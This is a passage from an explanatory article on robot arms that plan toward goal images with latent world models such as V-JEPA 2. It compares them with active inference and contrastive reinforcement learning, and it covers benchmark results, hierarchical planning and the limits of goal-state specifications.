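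At each step, the robot samples 800 possible actions, improves them over ten rounds and chooses the one whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal image. It carries out that action, looks again and repeats. This takes 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a model that generates video.

The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The table compares it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, which they had adapted to goal images with hindsight relabelling.

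| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

The pick-and-place results needed more human help than the others. The researchers supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and set how many steps the robot should spend on each. They also tried camera positions by hand until one worked, because the robot has to infer from the image alone which way its commands will move the arm.

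*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) measured how much the extra pictures mattered. With only the final picture, the V-JEPA 2 planner failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. To fetch an object, the hand first has to move away from its final position, and the planner avoids moves that increase the distance to the goal. The paper adds a second world model that predicts further ahead from compressed sequences of actions. The robot plans with this model first and uses the first predicted state as an intermediate goal for the ordinary planner. This raised success to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box without requiring photographs of the intermediate steps.

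Later systems from 2026 have improved on this line in different ways:

- **More data and larger models.** Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Prediction error fell predictably with computing power, and success at planning rose with it. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often dropped it.
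- **Features organised by object.** *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 86.1% success across four kinds of arm task, against 35.2% for the newer V-JEPA 2.1. At placing objects, the rates were 76.7% and zero.
- **Practice on the robot.** *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) adds a model of what the robot's own lower-level planner can reach. In six real tasks, it succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before practice and 64 after 360 practice attempts. The V-JEPA 2 planner, which had the same number of practice attempts, succeeded in 24. When a cup blocked a drawer, the new system moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, against 3.

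These figures come from different robots and tasks, so they do not form a ranking. But they show that a real arm can carry out multi-stage tasks from one picture, without a reward function or active inference.

### What active inference would add

V-JEPA 2's planning score can also be written as a preference prior, in the form of a Laplace distribution centred on the goal image's features. The distribution's negative logarithm is the sum of the absolute differences from those features, plus a constant, and the planner minimises this sum. The planner therefore uses the preference part of expected free energy and leaves out the information gain. A supporter of active inference could count the planner as a special case, but its designers did not need the theory to build it.

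| | Active inference | Contrastive reinforcement learning | Planning towards a goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people give the goal | Probabilities for outcomes, often derived from a reward | One state, or a few of its coordinates | One image, sometimes with intermediate ones |
| Uncertainty | Explicit beliefs about states and sometimes about the model | A chance of reaching the goal, with no measure of doubt about that estimate | One predicted future for each plan |
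| Exploration | Sought through information gain in agents that keep that term | Emerges as the agent pursues a goal | Left to whoever recorded the data, unless the robot practises |
| Largest tasks | A real arm with 64 learned movements; simulated arms with camera images | A simulated humanoid in a maze | Real arms in unfamiliar laboratories |

The goal-image planners' main weakness is their handling of uncertainty. Suppose a closed pot contains a ball in 60% of similar recordings. A model trained on absolute differences, like V-JEPA 2's, does best by predicting the likelier case, so the robot plans as though the ball were certainly there. A model trained on squared differences, like DINO-WM's, does best by predicting a blend of a full pot and an empty one. Neither prediction gives the robot a reason to lift the lid and look, or to make a small test movement when it is unsure of its camera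 angle. Such a movement would have spared Assran and colleagues some of their work with the camera.

A contrastive agent could learn to seek information without an information term in its objective. If it reaches the door more often after switching on the light, the critic will give a higher score to using the switch. But it has to discover this by trial and error, whereas an active inference agent with a good model can work out in advance that the light would be informative.

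Active inference therefore offers something these methods lack, but mostly for tasks with important hidden information. There is stronger evidence that these methods work on larger problems. Nuijten and de Vries's agent, which gives the best evidence for information gain, worked with two to six numbers at a time. However, researchers have not compared the three approaches on the same tasks, and the goal-image planners learned from far more data.

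### Goals that are not places to reach

The implied reward of contrastive reinforcement learning depends only on whether the agent is in the goal state. It can express a goal of reaching a state and staying there, but it doesn't account for how the agent gets there, except that sooner is better. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot arm that carries a full cup carefully and arrives ten steps later loses about 10% of its score, even if its owner wants the cup moved gently.

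A single goal state also cannot represent a continuing activity, such as stirring a pot or patrolling two rooms. It cannot express degrees of preference either, such as preferring a cup left on the table to a broken one. A preference prior can express those degrees, and an agent that matches its prior can divide its time between the two rooms.

Designers can turn some goals about how a task is done into goals about states by adding missing information to the state, such as the cup's speed or a record of recent movements. But someone has to choose what to include. Eysenbach and colleagues, for example, defined the goal for a four-legged robot by its position alone. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) calls this kind of work "goal engineering" and contrasts it with reward engineering. Extra sensors can also help. In *FeelWorld*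 (2026), a robot that planned with touch and vision inserted a USB plug in 75% of trials, compared with 37.5% for V-JEPA 2, which used only vision.

Safety may need a separate signal. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and Xu (2026) show that contrastive agents overestimate their chances of reaching a goal when training ignores attempts that end in failure, which can reinforce dangerous actions. They add one bit of information that records whether each attempt ended in failure. In 12 simulated tasks, the agent spent at least as much time at its goal as before, and clearly more in nine. Someone still has to define failure, so the method still requires a small part of reward design.

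Another reply is to show the robot the whole task instead of its result. The system in *JEPA-ICL* (2026) watches a video of a person doing the task. After training on 15 tasks, it succeeded in 80% of attempts at them, 12 percentage points more than the next best system. With 45 training tasks, it beat the best system that read a written caption by 6.5 points. A video can show the order and manner of the movements, but these scores measure whether the robot completed the task, not whether it copied the manner.

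Language can state many of the missing goals, such as "carry it slowly" or "keep stirring until I come back". Assran and colleagues and *H-JEPA* (2026) both name language goals as a next step for world models that plan in feature space. Other robot models already take written instructions. In the pick-and-place test of *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the best of these, π0.5, succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box, compared with 70% and 60% for the planner that used a goal image. The image planner had also trained on about 1/77 as much data. But a picture can show well where an object should go, so this test was a poor measure of the advantages of language goals.
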